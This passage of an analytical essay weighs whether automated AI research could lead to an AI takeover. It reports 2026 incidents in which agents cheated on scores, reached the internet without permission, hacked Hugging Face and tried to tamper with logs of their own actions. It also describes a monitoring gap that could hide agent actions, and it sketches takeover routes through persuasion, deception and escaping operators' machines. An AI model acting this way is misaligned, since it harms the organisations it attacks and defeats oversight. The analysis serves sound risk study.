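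Their agents also sometimes cheated. Monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported none of the flagged methods as successes, but they add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A misaligned agent that did try could use safety research to corrupt its successors.

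A laboratory with a four-month lead could use it for safety research, if it were willing to hold back its work on capability. How much safety research it could complete would depend on how much of the work people still had to do. If AI did all of it ten times as fast as people, the laboratory would complete 40 months' worth. If people still had to do a tenth of the work, it would complete about 21 months' worth, and if they had to do half, only about seven.

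## Which premises automated research leaves open

A software intelligence explosion would give an AI system, or its owners, an enormous lead in software. Whether a catastrophe followed would depend on the system's goals, whether its abilities extended beyond software, how it could use them to gain power, and whether people let the process run that far.

### What the systems want

The speed at which AI improves doesn't determine its goals. A laboratory that fits ten years of progress into one could produce a system that seeks power or one that does what its developers intended. The fourth classical premise, that the dominant system's goals are likely to be wrong, therefore needs separate evidence about how AI systems behave.

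Some of the most serious evidence for it comes from the summer of 2026. In the Hugging Face incident, as Chan and colleagues describe it, OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, accessed the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. OpenAI then reviewed its models' activity more widely. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

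Anthropic found four cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and Anthropic says their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, although an error had left them connected. A system that attacks a real target while believing the target is simulated may have faulty reasoning rather than bad goals. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, blames a mixture of flawed reasoning, harmful actions and weak safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 also took a series of unauthorised actions in a separate test, which the connection error can't explain because the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

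The best evidence on the other side is that such cases seem rare. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and missed the fourth case. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. If all four came from the smaller set, the rate is about one in 35,000. Over the larger set, it is about one in 120 million. If 20 million automated researchers each produced one transcript a day, the first rate would mean more than 500 break-ins a day, and the second about one every six days. The first rate is probably too high for ordinary work, because it comes from hacking tests without the usual safeguards. The second may be too low, because automated researchers would have more freedom than most present systems, and because Anthropic missed one case at first and could have missed more.

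The incidents also don't show that any system had a lasting aim. An agent that breaks rules to finish a test may stop when the test ends, while the classical argument requires a system that pursues its goals across many tasks and over a long period. The attempt to tamper with records is more worrying because people can't correct behaviour they can't see. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

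There is good evidence that capable agents sometimes break rules to complete a task, but much weaker evidence that they have long-term goals that conflict with their developers' aims. Automated safety research has reduced known faults, but it can't rule out unknown ones. Anthropic has agreed to let METR independently investigate its incidents, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

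The classical AI takeover requires the system's goals to be wrong. Correct goals make catastrophe less likely but don't rule it out, because people could still use an obedient system to seize power. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios story reposted by Ya Libnan, quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI as warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is far beyond human understanding. Losing control of a perfectly aligned AI need not be a disaster, but people who can't understand a system's decisions also can't confirm that its goals are right. The warning is therefore a good reason not to rely on apparent alignment.

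### Narrow and broad abilities

The feedback loop doesn't need premise F, that the gains will reach abilities that matter outside AI research. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow abilities, the ones useful for improving algorithms, feed the loop. How fast broad ones improve depends on how much they gain from better algorithms:

growth rate of broad ability = *e* × growth rate of *A*

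Here *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms, and *e* is the percentage gain in broad ability from a 1 per cent gain in *A*. If *e* falls as *A* rises, broad progress can slow while algorithms improve faster and faster. The table uses the earlier example, in which each doubling of software quality makes software progress 1.31 times as fast, so after nine doublings it is about 11 times as fast as at the start.

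| Change in *e* with each doubling of *A* | Speed of broad progress after nine doublings, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| None | 11 times |
| Falls by 10% | 4 times |
| Falls by 24% | About the same |
| Falls by half | About a forty-fifth |

In the last row, AI research is well into an explosion while progress in other fields has nearly stopped.

Mathematics and coding are the fields where *e* is most likely to hold up, because a computer can often check the answer. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes an October 2026 example in which Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again without human help between rounds. Some of the designs improved on published circuits by a factor of ten or more. In November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased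 Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, though the attack takes too much computing power to be practical.

In biology, where feedback is slow, *e* is more likely to fall. An AI could get much better at proposing drugs that look promising without getting equally good at finding ones that work.

Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term. They imagine solutions to old mathematical puzzles and advances in computational chemistry alongside slow progress in messier fields. AI research itself could be split in the same way, since AI agents might be good at the improvements that benchmarks measure but poor at finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn efficiently in unfamiliar settings. In METR's note on the work, two of its authors include abilities specific to research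 among the reasons an acceleration might fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of those reasons overwhelming.

The split might not last, however. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a narrow system, while trying to raise a benchmark score, could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. One such discovery might be enough, and a laboratory would be most likely to make it while its research was running many times faster than usual.

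If AI gained no useful ability outside AI research, a takeover would fail, because taking over requires at least some skill at planning, deception or hacking. If the gains reached only some fields, such as hacking, catastrophe would be less likely but still possible. Chan and colleagues add that society would have more time to respond if AI became superhuman in a few fields long before it became superhuman in general.

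### From software to power

Even an AI that surpassed people in every field might not speed up technology very much. Chan and colleagues give three reasons: scientific experiments take time, new technologies may need supply chains for specialised materials, and developers have to comply with regulations. Suppose a weapons programme spends two years on design and eight on building and testing. If AI makes only the design work 100 times as fast, the programme still takes about eight years. Better designs would presumably mean fewer failed tests, but AI could hardly make the building and testing 100 times as fast.

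AI also depends on data centres, which local people can oppose. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that developers cancelled at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition, and that cancellations over three years totalled 85 billion dollars. In a software intelligence explosion, existing chips would be enough for AI to keep improving itself, so such cancellations would do more to limit what AI did afterwards than to prevent the explosion.

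Slowness can both protect institutions from AI and leave them vulnerable to it. A ministry that takes two years to adopt an AI system can't hand its decisions to one next month, but it may take just as long to learn to defend itself against one. Cunningham and colleagues expect regulation, law and democratic procedures to lag behind a rapid acceleration. They also warn that fast technological change could give political elites a temporary surge in power, allowing those elites to capture institutions.

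An AI might gain power without building anything. Suppose a hacking campaign takes ten weeks, of which nine and a half are work at a computer. If AI does that work 100 times as fast, the campaign takes about four days. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without needing a factory. When OpenAI later had agents test its own defences, they found a serious flaw in a compression tool that much of the web relies on.

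But access to computers would not give an AI control of a country, because owners can disconnect machines and an intruder in a government's network can't make soldiers obey it. An AI would have to influence people. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with privileged access to a frontier system could use it for targeted persuasion of important decision-makers. An AI acting for itself might try the same. It could also pay people to do physical work, deceive them into doing it, or give them orders through a company that had already let it manage their jobs. People already run the factories, laboratories and armies, so an AI that could direct them would not have to replace them first. These helpers would still work at human speed, though, and some might refuse or warn others.

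The protection these delays give therefore depends on whether people notice the danger in time. Several years without robot factories would be very valuable if people knew that a system had escaped or had the wrong goals, but otherwise they may spend those years building the factories and connecting the system to them. Chan and colleagues also warn that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' computers, in networks that are hard to contain. If AI gains physical power slowly, catastrophe is still possible but less likely, and it would probably come later.

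### Whether people let it run

Premise G is that developers and governments will let the loop run. Events in 2026 are evidence both for and against it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model bypassed safeguards and reached the internet. The company says the pause hurt its competitive position. It resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access.

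On 30 November, Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would extend the delay if security was still unsatisfactory then. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also introduced an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

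These decisions are evidence against the view that competition will always prevent a pause. But the pauses were brief and limited, and the companies meant to continue once they had improved their safeguards, so the decisions show that a laboratory may delay the loop but not that it would give it up.

Many people inside the companies wanted more than voluntary delays. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. According to the statement, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September.

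The US government rejected the companies' appeal for a slowdown. Two days after the appeal, President Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, name competition at home and abroad and the profit motive as further obstacles. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, but there was still no new law by the end of November. On 3 December, the White House and the signatories set dates for the companies to hire external auditors, by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls, by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures could make development safer, but they don't limit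 its pace.

The government's position may change. Cunningham and colleagues note that the Trump administration reacted to Claude Mythos despite its earlier hands-off approach, which they see as a reason to take political barriers more seriously. Some objections to slowing down don't depend on denying the danger. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, argues that the rules proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would impose fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small developers can't. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. An agreement between rivals might also break competition law. UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the longer Chinese version of the article on Anthropic's delay, reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would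 be legal. A law that applied to everyone would remove the competition-law problem but not the other two.

Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies can use a much stronger model to develop the next one. The table shows how many times longer each round of the loop would take with such a wait, if no work on capabilities took place during the wait.

| Length of a round without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
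|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 30 days | 1.5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 days | 2.4 | 7 | 10 |

A fixed wait adds proportionally little time to long rounds and much more to short ones, so it would slow an explosion far more than it slows present research. It would also set a minimum generation time, and so rule out growth to infinity by a definite date. The actual effect would be smaller than the table shows, because a company could keep using its older models during the wait. Each round could also still bring a very large gain. Ord mentions another possible restriction, a limit on monthly gains in capability, which would address large gains directly if anyone could measure capability well enough.

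A pause would put a company further behind as progress accelerated. If a company and its rival were both progressing ten times as fast as now, a six-week pause would leave the company behind by 60 weeks of progress at today's pace. The willingness to pause that companies showed in 2026 may therefore not last into an intelligence explosion, when pausing would matter most. Rapid progress might frighten governments into acting, but they would have little time to pass a law.

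If every developer able to automate AI research permanently stopped before rapid takeoff began, catastrophe by this route would not happen. Short pauses by one or two companies only make it less likely, and mainly if the companies use the time to improve safety.

### When multiplying probabilities misleads

Suppose someone gives each of the four open premises an even chance: that the system's goals are wrong, that its abilities are broad, that it can turn those abilities into power, and that people let the process run. Multiplying the four probabilities gives about a 6 per cent chance that all four are true, which is correct only if the premises are independent.

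They probably aren't, because one fact about AI could make several of them true. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, AI learns so well that its skills carry over easily to new fields, including persuasion and hiding its faults, and each premise has an 80 per cent chance. In the other, AI learns new skills with difficulty and each premise has a 20 per cent chance. Overall, each premise still has an even chance, but the chance that all four are true is

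(0.8^4 + 0.2^4) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.21,

or 21 per cent, more than three times the simple product.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also give too high a figure if the premises are correlated. If wrong goals and a decision to let the loop run each have an even chance, multiplying gives 25 per cent for both together. But wrong goals may lead to misbehaviour that people notice. Suppose people let the loop run in 20 per cent of cases where the goals are wrong and in 80 per cent where they are right. Each premise still has an even chance, but both are true in only 10 per cent of cases. OpenAI's September pause fits this pattern, since it followed misbehaviour the company had detected. A system that concealed its goals would not provoke the same response.

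Multiplying the probabilities also treats every premise as necessary for catastrophe, although some only make it more likely. Suppose that a false premise cuts the chance of catastrophe to a fifth of what it would be if the premise were true. A premise with a 50 per cent chance of being true then multiplies the total by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, which is 0.6. Four such independent premises give about 13 per cent, twice the original answer.

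Carlsmith's method accounts for correlation in principle, because he estimates each probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. It is hard to apply because the later estimates concern a world very unlike the present one. For example, someone estimating whether governments would step in should assume that AI already does nearly all AI research, that its goals are wrong, and that nobody may have noticed, rather than simply extrapolate from the politics of 2026.
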